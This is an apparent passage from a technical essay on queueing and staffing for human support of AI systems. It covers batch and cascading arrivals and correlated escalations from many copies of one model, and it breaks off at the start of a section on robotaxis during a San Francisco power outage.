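The next table applies the rule to a load with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. It leaves out Poisson variation and assumes that the manager learns the exact load before calling surge staff. The last row repeats the earlier result for a service with no surge staff, where each hour of shortage costs five times as much as a staff hour. Costs are in base staff hours per hour of operation.

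| Cost of a surge hour | Base staff | Average surge staff | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 957 | 65 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 1,043 | 22 | 1,109 |
| No surge staff | 1,084 | 0 | 1,140 |

At a price of 1.5, surge staff reduce the cost of uncertainty from 140 to 55. They save less if the forecast before the shift is still uncertain, because the manager will sometimes call in too many people and sometimes too few. With a correlation of 0.6 between morning and afternoon counts, for example, the midday update removes only about 40 percent of the variance in the afternoon rate.

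### The time that extra staff need to arrive

Extra staff reduce waiting during a surge only if they start before it ends. Suppose a service with 1,100 staff has a load of 1,500 for one hour, leaving it 400 people short. An outside provider that is already connected and has free capacity can take the excess calls immediately. On-call staff who need 30 minutes to start can cover at most half of the shortage, even if the manager calls all 400 in the first minute. Staff who need two hours arrive after the surge has ended and can only help clear the requests still waiting.

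## Batches, bursts and the time a backlog takes to clear

If several hundred requests arrive within a minute, the people already on duty have to handle them because extra staff can't be brought in fast enough. Queueing theorists call requests that arrive at the same moment a batch. Passengers from one flight reach a car rental desk together, and many copies of one AI model may send requests for help together when they encounter the same new situation. Requests spread over a few minutes have nearly the same effect if each takes much longer than that to handle.

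### How batches increase the number of staff needed

Suppose that batches of b requests arrive as a Poisson process and that handling times are exponential. As in the argument for the square-root rule, imagine unlimited staff, so that work on every request starts immediately. The average number of busy staff is still the offered load R, but the number varies more than it would if requests arrived one at a time.

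Daw and Pender (2018), in *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals*, proved that the number of busy staff is a sum of Poisson quantities, each multiplied by a constant. The variance follows in three steps:

1. A batch starts with b requests in service and loses them one at a time. When j are left, any of the j can finish next, so the batch stays at that size for 1/j of the mean handling time on average.
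2. R/b batches arrive per mean handling time. The number of batches with exactly j requests left therefore has a Poisson distribution with a mean of R/(bj), and the numbers for different values of j are independent.
3. Each of these batches occupies j people. Multiplying a Poisson quantity by j multiplies its variance by j², so these batches contribute j² × R/(bj), or jR/b.

Adding the contributions for all sizes from 1 to b gives

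variance = (R/b) × (1 + 2 + ... + b) = R(b + 1)/2

When requests arrive singly, the variance is R, as in a Poisson distribution. With a load of 100 and batches of 20, it is 1,050. The next table applies the square-root rule to a load of 100, with β set to 1.28 to target a 10 percent chance of waiting.

| Requests per batch | Variance of the number of busy staff | Staff under the normal approximation |
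|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 113 |
| 5 | 300 | 123 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 142 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 191 |
| 1,000 | 50,050 | 387 |

The workload is the same in every row, and only the grouping of requests changes. If batch sizes vary, the service needs even more staff, because large batches raise the variance by more than small ones reduce it. For example, if half the batches contain 10 requests and half contain 30, the variance is 1,300 and the service needs 147 people.

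Requests in one batch may also take similar times to handle, because they have the same cause. Pang and Whitt study this case in *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*. In the extreme, all 20 requests take equally long, so they all finish together. The variance is then R × b, or 2,000, and the normal approximation gives 158 staff instead of 142. *The Impact of Dependent Service Times on Large-Scale Service Systems* also concludes that, in general, such dependence changes the variance of the number of busy staff, and therefore the margin, but not the average.

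### Where the normal approximation fails

The approximation works best when many batches are in progress at once. With batches of 20 and a load of 100, five batches arrive per mean handling time. For a 10 percent target the rule gives 142 staff, and in the imagined service with unlimited staff the number busy reaches 142 about 11 percent of the time. The approximation is less accurate for a stricter target. For a 0.1 percent target the rule gives 201 staff, but the number busy reaches 201 about 0.36 percent of the time, because large values are more common than under a normal distribution.

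When requests arrive singly, the chance that a request has to wait is the same as the chance that everyone is busy when it arrives. This is no longer true when requests arrive in batches of 20. With 142 staff, there is about an 11 percent chance that everyone is busy when a batch arrives, but about a 23 percent chance that at least one request in the batch has to wait, because all 20 can start immediately only if at least 20 people are free.

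The last row of the table shows how misleading the first measure can be. With batches of 1,000 and a load of 100, a batch arrives once every ten handling times. About 47 percent of the time, nobody in the imagined service is busy, while the fitted normal distribution gives a one in three chance of a negative number of busy staff. The suggested 387 people would be enough about 90 percent of the time, but at least 613 of the 1,000 requests in every batch would have to wait.

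### A study of remote help for autonomous vehicles

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) applies batch models to people who help autonomous vehicles remotely. A disengagement is a moment when a vehicle cannot continue without human help. Under look-ahead assistance, a proposed method that the paper considers, one disengagement creates many requests.

As the vehicle approaches an uncertain situation, it sends its current state to the support center, where software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold. Operators choose or draw a path for each one. The vehicle receives their answers before it reaches the situation and uses the ones that match what happens. Simulating more futures covers more of the unlikely events, and giving the same future to several operators makes the answers more accurate. Larger batches of requests therefore make the vehicle safer but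 require more operators.

#### The large-batch limit

To find the number of operators, Daw and colleagues set the staff at c × n, where n is the batch size and c is the number of operators per task in a typical batch. They divide the number of tasks in the system by n and examine what happens to this ratio as n becomes very large.

Differences between individual handling times average out within a large batch. If 1,000 tasks start together and last one minute on average, about 368 remain after a minute, usually give or take 15 or so. The arrival times of batches do not average out, because larger batches do not mean more batches. In the limit of large batches, the scaled workload jumps at random moments and drains predictably between jumps. It falls at a constant rate while all operators are busy, and exponentially once some are free. Mathematicians call this a storage process and also use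 it to model water in a dam.

In this limit, c depends on how often batches arrive, how long tasks take and how often the service may exceed its capacity, but not on the batch size. If batches become twice as large, the service needs twice as many staff, so larger batches bring no economy of scale like the one for single requests.

#### Data and results

The vehicle data came from reports that California requires from companies testing on public roads. In 2018, GM Cruise averaged 5,204.9 miles per disengagement and Waymo 11,154.3. For an urban taxi fleet, Daw and colleagues used the Cruise rate, assumed 70,000 miles a year per vehicle and examined the evening shift, which accounts for 63 percent of New York taxis' miles. Tasks took one minute on average, and the staffing target was for tasks in the system to outnumber operators at most 0.1 percent of the time.

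For a fleet of 1,000 taxis and batches averaging 500 tasks, the remote center needed no more than 1,000 operators. With smaller batches or larger fleets, it needed far fewer operators than vehicles. The study concludes that remote centers were already a more efficient use of staff than a safety driver in every car.

The case with batches of 500 is less favorable than it sounds. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, the fleet has about two disengagements an hour, which keep only 16 operators busy on average. Nearly all the others are idle most of the time, yet about one batch in 12 has more than 1,000 tasks under the assumed distribution of batch sizes. The 0.1 percent target allows this because it limits how often the center is full, not how many batches have to wait.

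A second calculation covers all traffic at the busiest hour in the ten largest US metropolitan areas, using Waymo's disengagement rate and the same 0.1 percent target. The table shows four of these areas and adds the ratio from the normal approximation in the same paper by Daw and colleagues.

| Metropolitan area | Miles driven a year (billions) | Published ratio of operators to batch size | Ratio from the normal approximation |
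|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 | 27.1 | 34 |
| Los Angeles | 71.8 | 21.5 | 27 |
| Minneapolis | 34.5 | 11.7 | 15 |
| Phoenix | 31.4 | 10.9 | 14 |

The published ratios appear too low for the stated target. New York's 27.1 is only about one standard deviation above its average load, so the load would exceed the center's capacity far more often than 0.1 percent of the time. The comparison with safety drivers still holds after the correction, since with batches of 100, a ratio of 34 means 3,400 operators for more than nine million vehicles.

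Both columns also support the claim that batch size matters more than arrival rate. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as many miles as Minneapolis, and therefore 2.1 times as many disengagements, but its ratio is only about 1.8 times as high. The earlier example, with a load of 100 and batches of 20, also supports the claim. Doubling the number of batches raises the staff needed from 142 to 259, while doubling the size of each batch raises it to 282, although the total number of requests is the same.

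These staffing calculations assume that disengagements form a Poisson process. They account for the many tasks that one vehicle creates, but not for an event that stops many vehicles at once, such as the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. They also assume the batch sizes. Waymo's safety report describes a team that answers a vehicle's questions and gives it context, which need not involve hundreds of tasks per request.

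#### Two tempting shortcuts

*How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), another version of the research, examines two ways to avoid a batch model. For a load of 100, the batch formula gives 142 staff. A planner could instead multiply the number of batches by their size and treat the result as an ordinary arrival rate. This gives 113 staff, which is too few because it leaves out the effect of requests arriving together. The planner could also imagine 20 separate queues, each receiving one request from every batch. Each queue has a load of 5 and needs eight people, or 160 in all, which is too many because it leaves out the saving from a single pool.

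Daw and colleagues also let batch size and arrival rate grow together. This restores some economy of scale, but the staffing margin still has to grow faster than the square root of the load.

In the published version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) apply the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City instead of vehicles. They find significant benefits from the tracing agency's decision to employ more staff than national guidance recommended. Changing when the public health data system delivered cases might have helped further. They also warn that when requests arrive in large batches, people can be kept waiting even if staff utilization is low, so a manager can't judge from average utilization whether there are enough staff.

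### Requests that lead to more requests

In a batch, one event produces all the requests at once. Requests can also set off further requests, for example when a customer who reports a fault tells others, who then check their own accounts and call. The standard model of this is the Hawkes process, in which each arrival raises the arrival rate and the increase fades exponentially. Daw and colleagues contrast this with the Cox process, where requests have no effect on the rate.

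Koops, Saxena and colleagues (2017), in *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input*, treat the arrivals as a family tree, in which each original request may have "children", and these may have children of their own. Suppose each request raises the rate by 0.4 requests a minute, and the increase fades at a speed of 0.5 per minute. A request then has 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, children on average. Writing m for this number, one original request leads to

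1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m)

requests in all, including itself. The sum is finite only if m is below 1. *Infinite-server System with Hawkes Arrivals and Hawkes Services* (2022) gives the equivalent condition for the service to remain stable, which is that the average jump in the rate must be smaller than the speed at which it fades. At m = 1 every chain still ends, but the average chain is infinitely long. Above 1, some chains grow forever in the model, although in practice they would run out of customers.

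Chains vary in length, so they make the count vary much more than batches of a fixed size do. Over an interval much longer than a typical chain, the dispersion ratio of the count approaches 1/(1 − m)², while for fixed batches it equals the batch size.

| Average number of children (m) | Average requests per chain | Dispersion ratio, chains | Dispersion ratio, fixed batches of the same average size |
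|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

When m is near 1, small changes in it have large effects on the total workload. If m rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the number of original requests stays the same, the total workload doubles.

There is no simple staffing formula for this model. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) notes that Gao and Zhu (2018) found a normal approximation for services with many original requests, but that its variance generally has no explicit formula. The mathematics is harder when the number of staff is limited, so the paper develops a numerical method that sets staffing levels from data. Koops and colleagues also analyze jumps with heavy tails, where a single request occasionally raises the rate enormously. A margin based on the standard deviation would then be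 unreliable.

### How long one surge takes to clear

For a surge that has already happened, simple arithmetic is more useful than a probability distribution. Take these invented figures:

- 50 staff are on duty, and each handles 2 requests a minute, so together they can handle 100 a minute.
- 80 ordinary requests arrive each minute.
- 1,000 extra requests arrive at once.

Ordinary requests keep coming, so only 20 of the 100 requests handled each minute reduce the backlog. It clears after 1,000 / 20, or 50 minutes. Someone who joins just behind the 1,000 waits only about 10 minutes, because the staff take requests in order and all 100 that they handle each minute are ahead of that person. Requests that arrive later join behind that person and don't lengthen the wait. In general,

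time to clear the backlog = backlog / (total capacity − ordinary arrivals)

wait for someone joining at the end = backlog / total capacity

Spare capacity determines the first figure and total capacity the second, so changing the number of staff affects them very differently.

| Staff | Spare capacity per minute | Time to clear | Wait just behind the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 250 minutes | 12 minutes |
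| 45 | 10 | 100 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 20 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 40 | 25 minutes | 8 minutes |

Cutting the staff from 50 to 45 doubles both the time to clear the backlog and the number of ordinary requests delayed, from 4,000 to 8,000, but adds only about a minute to the longest wait. With 50 staff, the total delay for all 5,000 affected requests is about 25,000 minutes. A surge of 2,000 would take twice as long to clear and cause four times the total delay, because twice as many requests would wait twice as long.

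The manager could shorten the wait for ordinary requests by handling them first. The total delay would not change, and the backlog would still take 50 minutes to clear because the same staff would have the same work. But the last request in the surge would wait 50 minutes instead of 10.

Chance affects the clearing time only moderately, giving it a standard deviation of about 5 minutes if handling times are exponential and ordinary arrivals are Poisson. An error in the ordinary arrival rate matters more. At 95 requests a minute instead of 80, clearing takes 200 minutes, and at 100 the backlog never clears. Follow-up requests also lengthen the clearing time. If each request in the surge leads to 0.5 more on average, and each of those does the same, the 1,000 requests become 2,000 and take about 100 minutes to clear.

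Large pools are vulnerable to surges because they normally need little spare capacity relative to their load. In the earlier example with five-minute calls, a load of 100 needed 113 staff and a load of 1,000 needed 1,041. Suppose each pool receives a proportional surge, 100 extra calls for the small one and 1,000 for the large one. The small pool clears its backlog in about 38 minutes and the large one in about two hours.

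### Whether staff work faster or slower under a backlog

The arithmetic assumes that people work at the same speed however long the queue is, but studies have found that they speed up in some conditions and slow down in others. Edie reported in 1954 that toll collectors took appreciably longer per vehicle in light traffic than in heavy traffic. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) found that hospital workers also sped up as their load increased, but slowed down after long periods of heavy load. Batt and Terwiesch (2016) found that service times first rose and then fell as load increased, with a total effect below 10 percent.

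Service speed can change for reasons other than the staff's own effort. Hillier and colleagues (2009) found that emergency departments treat patients more slowly when the rest of the hospital is full. The arrangement of the queue can also affect speed. At one supermarket, cashiers with their own queues were about 10.7 percent faster than those who shared a queue of the same length, mainly because people put in less effort when they share the work. Sharing also changed the length of the queue in a way that made cashiers faster, which reduced the overall difference to about 7 percent.

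Working faster can also lower quality. In intensive care, shortening a patient's stay can make readmission more likely. A support team that rushes its answers may get some of the same questions again. The next table shows how such changes would affect the invented surge of 1,000 requests if they lasted until the backlog cleared. "Redone" means that an answer fails and the request returns to the queue.

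| Change during the backlog | Requests resolved per minute | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 minutes |
| Staff work 10 percent faster | 110 | 33 minutes |
| Staff work 10 percent slower | 90 | 100 minutes |
| 10 percent of answers have to be redone | 90 | 100 minutes |
| 10 percent faster, but 10 percent redone | 99 | 53 minutes |
| Staff work 20 percent slower | 80 | Never |

If staff work 10 percent faster, the backlog clears 17 minutes sooner, but if they work 10 percent slower, it takes 50 minutes longer. Some evidence suggests that staff would work faster in a short surge and slower in a long one, which would make long backlogs last even longer. But that evidence comes from toll booths, hospitals and a supermarket, where the work is quite different from answering questions for an AI system.

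## Copies of one AI model that ask for help at the same time

Companies often run one AI model as thousands of copies, each with its own task. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. A copy that can't settle something alone may escalate, which means asking a person for a decision, an answer or help. When an event gives bank customers a reason to call, many ignore it, put off calling or already know the answer. Copies of one model differ much less from each other, so a single event or change can be a common trigger that makes thousands of them more likely to escalate.

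### The variance when copies are correlated

Suppose N copies are at work, and each has a probability p of asking for help in a given interval. Count 1 for a copy that asks and 0 for one that doesn't. Each copy's count then has a variance of p(1 − p), and if the correlation between any two copies is ρ, each pair has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

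variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 copies and p = 1 percent, 100 copies ask for help on average. If they ask independently, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is 101 and the standard deviation is about 100.

A correlation of 0.01 matters because it applies to about 50 million pairs of copies. In each pair, when one copy asks for help, the chance that the other asks in the same interval rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

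The mixed Poisson model leads to the same result. If all copies share a probability of asking that changes from one interval to the next, ρ is the variance of that probability divided by p(1 − p). In the example, the standard deviation of the shared probability is almost as large as its mean, while for the call centers and the emergency department in the earlier table, the standard deviation of the rate was between 6 and 26 percent of its mean.

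A manager can estimate ρ from the total counts without tracking pairs. When p is small, ρ is roughly (dispersion ratio − 1) / N, so a dispersion ratio of 100 with 10,000 copies gives a ρ of about 0.01. Like the dispersion ratio, ρ depends on the length of the interval.

### A floor that more copies do not lower

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

relative standard deviation = √{[(1 − p)/p] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]}

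As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N approaches zero but ρ does not change, so the relative standard deviation never falls below √[ρ(1 − p)/p], which is 99.5 percent in the example.

| Copies | Average requests | Relative standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Relative standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.5 percent | 140.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31.5 percent | 104.3 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 percent | 100.0 percent |
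| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 percent | 99.5 percent |

With a ρ of 0.01, almost all of the usual saving from a larger pool is gone by 1,000 copies.

The floor is higher for a model that rarely asks for help. At the same ρ, it is 316 percent when p is 0.1 percent. If a better model no longer asks routine questions but still responds to the same common triggers, the average number of requests falls while the surges stay as large as before.

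### Pooling more than one model

A pool of staff regains some of the saving if it serves different models. Suppose it serves 5,000 copies of each of two models, with a ρ of 0.01 within each model, and the two models' requests have independent triggers. Each model contributes 50 requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. The variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of about 71, compared with 100 for 10,000 copies of one model.

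This saving disappears if one event affects both models equally, because the pool then behaves as if all 10,000 copies were the same. A power outage, a change in the law or a fault in software they share could have this effect. The table divides 10,000 copies equally among several models, with an average of 100 requests in every case.

| Models in the pool | Standard deviation, independent triggers | Correlation between models half as high as within | Correlation between models as high as within |
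|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| 4 | 51 | 79 | 100 |
| 10 | 33 | 74 | 100 |

If the same average load is split evenly among the models, total requests vary more with ten models whose request counts have a correlation of 0.5 than with two independent models. So the number of models, or of companies that supply them, is a poor guide to how much spare capacity a pool needs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about errors and recommends measuring how similarly the models behave. A service that logs requests by model can check whether the counts for different models rise at the same times.

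### Why the variance does not settle the number of staff

Very different services can have the same mean and the same ρ. Suppose each interval lasts half an hour and each request needs half an hour of work, so the number of requests per interval is also the offered load. In one service, about 97 copies ask in each of 999 intervals out of 1,000, and about 3,240 ask in the remaining one. The average is 100 and ρ is 0.01, as before. In another service with the same average and ρ, the shared probability of asking varies smoothly from interval to interval, following a gamma distribution.

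The next table gives the staff that each service needs if the requests may exceed the staff in at most 1 percent of intervals.

| Pattern of requests | ρ | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 0 | about 123 |
| Smoothly varying probability | 0.01 | about 460 |
| Rare surge | 0.01 | about 120 |

Adding 2.33 standard deviations to the mean would give 333 staff, which is far too few for the smooth pattern and nearly three times the number needed to meet the target for the rare surge. The service with rare surges needs slightly fewer people than the one with independent copies, because its surge falls within the 1 percent of intervals that the target excludes and its other intervals have slightly fewer requests than average.

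With 120 staff, the surge leaves more than 3,100 requests waiting. Only about 23 staff are spare in an ordinary half-hour, so the backlog takes nearly three days to clear, and the last request from the surge waits about 13 hours. Such a surge happens once every three weeks on average. A manager whose records contain no surge would estimate ρ to be close to zero.

### Shared situations and shared updates

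DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the step between an input and an escalation. An AI model makes a prediction and estimates its chance of being right. Acting on a wrong prediction has an error cost, while asking a person always has a labor cost. Asking is cheaper on average when

(1 − chance of being right) × error cost > labor cost

so the model should ask whenever its estimate is below

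threshold = 1 − labor cost / error cost

If an error costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75 percent.

Suppose a supplier adds a required field to its order form overnight. In the morning, thousands of copies that place orders reach the new field, and their instructions contain no value for it. Each copy guesses a value and estimates a 60 percent chance that it is right. That is below the 75 percent needed to proceed without asking, so each copy asks a person. Copies with other work carry on as usual. This is a shared situation, like the power outage that robotaxis encountered in San Francisco in December 2025. The surge ends if the supplier removes the field or all copies receive the missing value. If staff answer one order at a time, every new order can raise the same question again.

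A shared update, such as a new version of the model, new instructions or a new rule about approval, changes the copies themselves. Suppose the model's estimate is below 75 percent on 1 percent of its tasks and between 75 and 78 percent on another 0.5 percent. If an update raises the threshold from 75 to 78 percent, p rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. An update that lowers every estimate by three points and leaves the threshold alone has the same effect. Each copy then asks about more of its ordinary tasks, even though nothing unusual has happened outside the service.

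For 10,000 copies and half-hour requests, the update raises the load from 100 to 150. The next table compares the update with a shared situation that sends 1,000 extra requests at once. Both services have 119 staff, the number the earlier rule gave for a load of 100 when the rate varies by 10 percent. The figures leave out chance variation.

| Time since the trigger | Backlog after the shared situation | Backlog after the update |
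|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 620 | 620 |
| 30 hours | 0 | 1,860 |
| 50 hours | 0 | 3,100 |

The backlog from the update grows until the company withdraws the update, adds staff or reduces the requests in another way, even though the update looks harmless at first. The same rule gives 175 staff for a load of 150. If the company raised staffing to 175 after 50 hours, clearing the 3,100 waiting requests would take about another 62 hours.

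The first half-hour after the update should already look suspicious, because a count of 150 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the usual mean of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. The count alone doesn't show the cause, but the content of the requests may. When copies face a shared situation, most of the extra requests concern that situation, while after an update they can come from many kinds of task.

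An update can also change how copies respond to a rare event without changing how often they ask for help on ordinary days. Suppose 8,000 copies encounter the event, and the update raises each copy's probability of asking for help from 10 percent to 40 percent. The expected surge then rises from 800 requests to 3,200, but request counts from ordinary days would not have shown the change.

### Evidence that models err on the same inputs

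Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

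Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. As models improve, those that share a pool may therefore be less independent than the pool's manager expects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with 91 percent for the best single model.

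Staffing depends on whether models have trouble with the same inputs, whichever wrong answers they give, so agreement on a wrong answer isn't the ρ in the variance formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer measure, the correlation between one run being wrong on a question and another run being wrong on it too. The study used four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between two different models.

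They also calculated how many independent forecasters a group of copies is worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the factor that inflates the variance of requests. As the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, the measured effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. For 10,000 copies with a ρ of 0.01, the formula gives an effective number of 99, meaning that their requests vary as much, relative to the mean, as those of 99 independent copies. At that ρ, adding more copies would never raise the effective number above 100.

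*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could have made all three models right on the same questions. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that differences in difficulty can also produce such correlations. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones correctly, and are otherwise independent. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.64. Jo argues that a claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. That choice matters less for staffing, because a hard input that reaches many copies at once is itself a shared trigger for requests, and the queue is equally long whatever made the copies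 agree.

These correlations are much higher than 0.01 because both models in a pair received the same question. In real use, two copies usually have different inputs. If two randomly chosen copies have the same input with probability s, and are independent otherwise, the correlation across the fleet is s times the correlation on the same input. If escalations were as correlated as the errors that Begin and colleagues measured within one model, an s of 1.5 percent would produce a ρ of 0.01. That would happen if about 1,200 of the 10,000 copies always worked on the same input and the rest had unrelated tasks.

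### Whether copies hesitate together

Copies that make the same error don't always ask for help. In the example of the order form, a model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 90 percent will not ask. Thousands of copies may then enter the same wrong value without asking the staff, and the first calls for help might come from customers whose orders had failed. This risk is considerable, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

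The same experiments also give some evidence that copies of a model will ask for help at the same time. They covered eight models and tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Each model received a case and was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act or escalate. All eight models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher. If many copies receive the same signal of accuracy and it drops, they should therefore all become more likely to ask for help.

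Training a model to follow the cost rule precisely could make the response more abrupt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to work out the expected cost of an error from the stated accuracy, and it then made the right choice in every test except one borderline case. If an error costs four times as much as a question and the stated accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent for all copies, every copy of a model trained this way should switch from acting to asking at the same time. The cost rule minimizes the average cost of each decision, but it doesn't include the time requests spend in a queue.

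*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives an agent the same web task on behalf of different simulated users. In one task, the agent asked all four users which year they meant, but it did not ask when it received the original, more complete instruction. All four runs asked because their requests left out the same detail.

Neither study reports the correlation between escalations, and the data from separate tests wouldn't show how often deployed copies receive the same input at the same time. The value of 0.01 is therefore only an illustration.

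### Differences between copies that lower the correlation

Copies have the same weights but different contexts, which include their instructions, the conversation so far and the documents they have read. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents working on tasks such as bookings asked questions in 78 percent of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, but in 16 percent when the user told them to act. If a company's customers write their own instructions, the same event will make only some copies ask. The company can remove this source of variation by giving every copy a standard instruction.

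Sampling also makes copies differ, because a model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between errors of the same model fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71 to 62 percent. Giving each copy a different role, such as a skeptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

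Training can have the opposite effect. In the same study, training models to give answers that raters prefer increased the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. So a new version of a model could raise ρ even if each copy asked for help as often as before.

If each copy decides at random whether to ask for help, a surge will be smaller but almost as certain to happen. For example, if 8,000 copies meet the same situation and each independently has a 50 percent chance of asking, the number that ask will usually be within 45 of 4,000.

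Giving the copies different tasks helps more, because most of them then never meet the situation. Copies also ask for help more often on some tasks than on others. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks. A mix of easy and difficult work, with copies at different stages, spreads the requests out. A company loses this benefit if it starts all the copies on the same demanding job at once.

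### Measured rates before and after a change

No developer appears to have published how often its deployed agents asked people for help before and after a model update. The closest comparison is a laboratory test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser and should ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In an addendum to its o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that the confirmation rate on the same test rose from 92 to 94 percent when a model based on o3 replaced one based on GPT-4o. If real use matched the test, requests would rise by about 2 percent, but the test doesn't measure how many questions users receive in practice.

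Other replacements could have much larger effects. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. It was 56 percent for a small model in the Qwen3.5 family and 81 percent for a large one, so the large model asked for help much more readily. The order was reversed in the GPT-5 family, at 91 percent for GPT-5-nano and 53 percent for the larger GPT-5-mini. A manager can't predict from a model's size whether an upgrade will bring more requests or fewer.

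Recent models also differ widely in how often they ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* found that on tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while the other seven models did so in 5 percent or fewer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that some model families ask too little and others ask unnecessary questions. It also found that training could improve a model's judgment about when to ask.

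Instructions can change how often a model asks for help, without any training. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 38 percent of the runs it did for simulated users. When a new instruction required it to ask at least one question before acting, it asked in every run, averaging 2.4 questions per run. The share of the work it completed correctly did not improve. A company that gave such an instruction to every copy could more than double the number of requests with no benefit to its customers.

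The largest measured change comes from a new approval process. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where most actions need no approval. In manual mode, it asks the user before it does anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent reviews these actions, and reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required approval in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of those denials ended with a question to the user.

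Anthropic made a similar mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 percent of the permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts before and after the change.

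In both products, users approve actions themselves, so requests don't join a shared queue. In a service with central staff, an automatic reviewer would greatly reduce the load, but it could also make requests surge together because all copies depend on it. If an update raised the reviewer's denial rate from 1 to 2 percent, requests to staff would double from about three to six per 10,000 actions. If the reviewer failed and every action outside the sandbox went to a person, staff would receive 720 requests per 10,000 actions.

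## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis on the streets, all running its driving software. The cars sent so many requests for help to the company's remote staff within a short time that answers came late, and cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections.

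The main source on the requests is Waymo's (2026) January 30 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for commercial robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's side, drawing on the records of dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff. The city doesn't keep those records to measure the effects of robotaxis, and it warns that staff busy with the emergency reported only part of what happened.

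### Why a car waits at a dark signal

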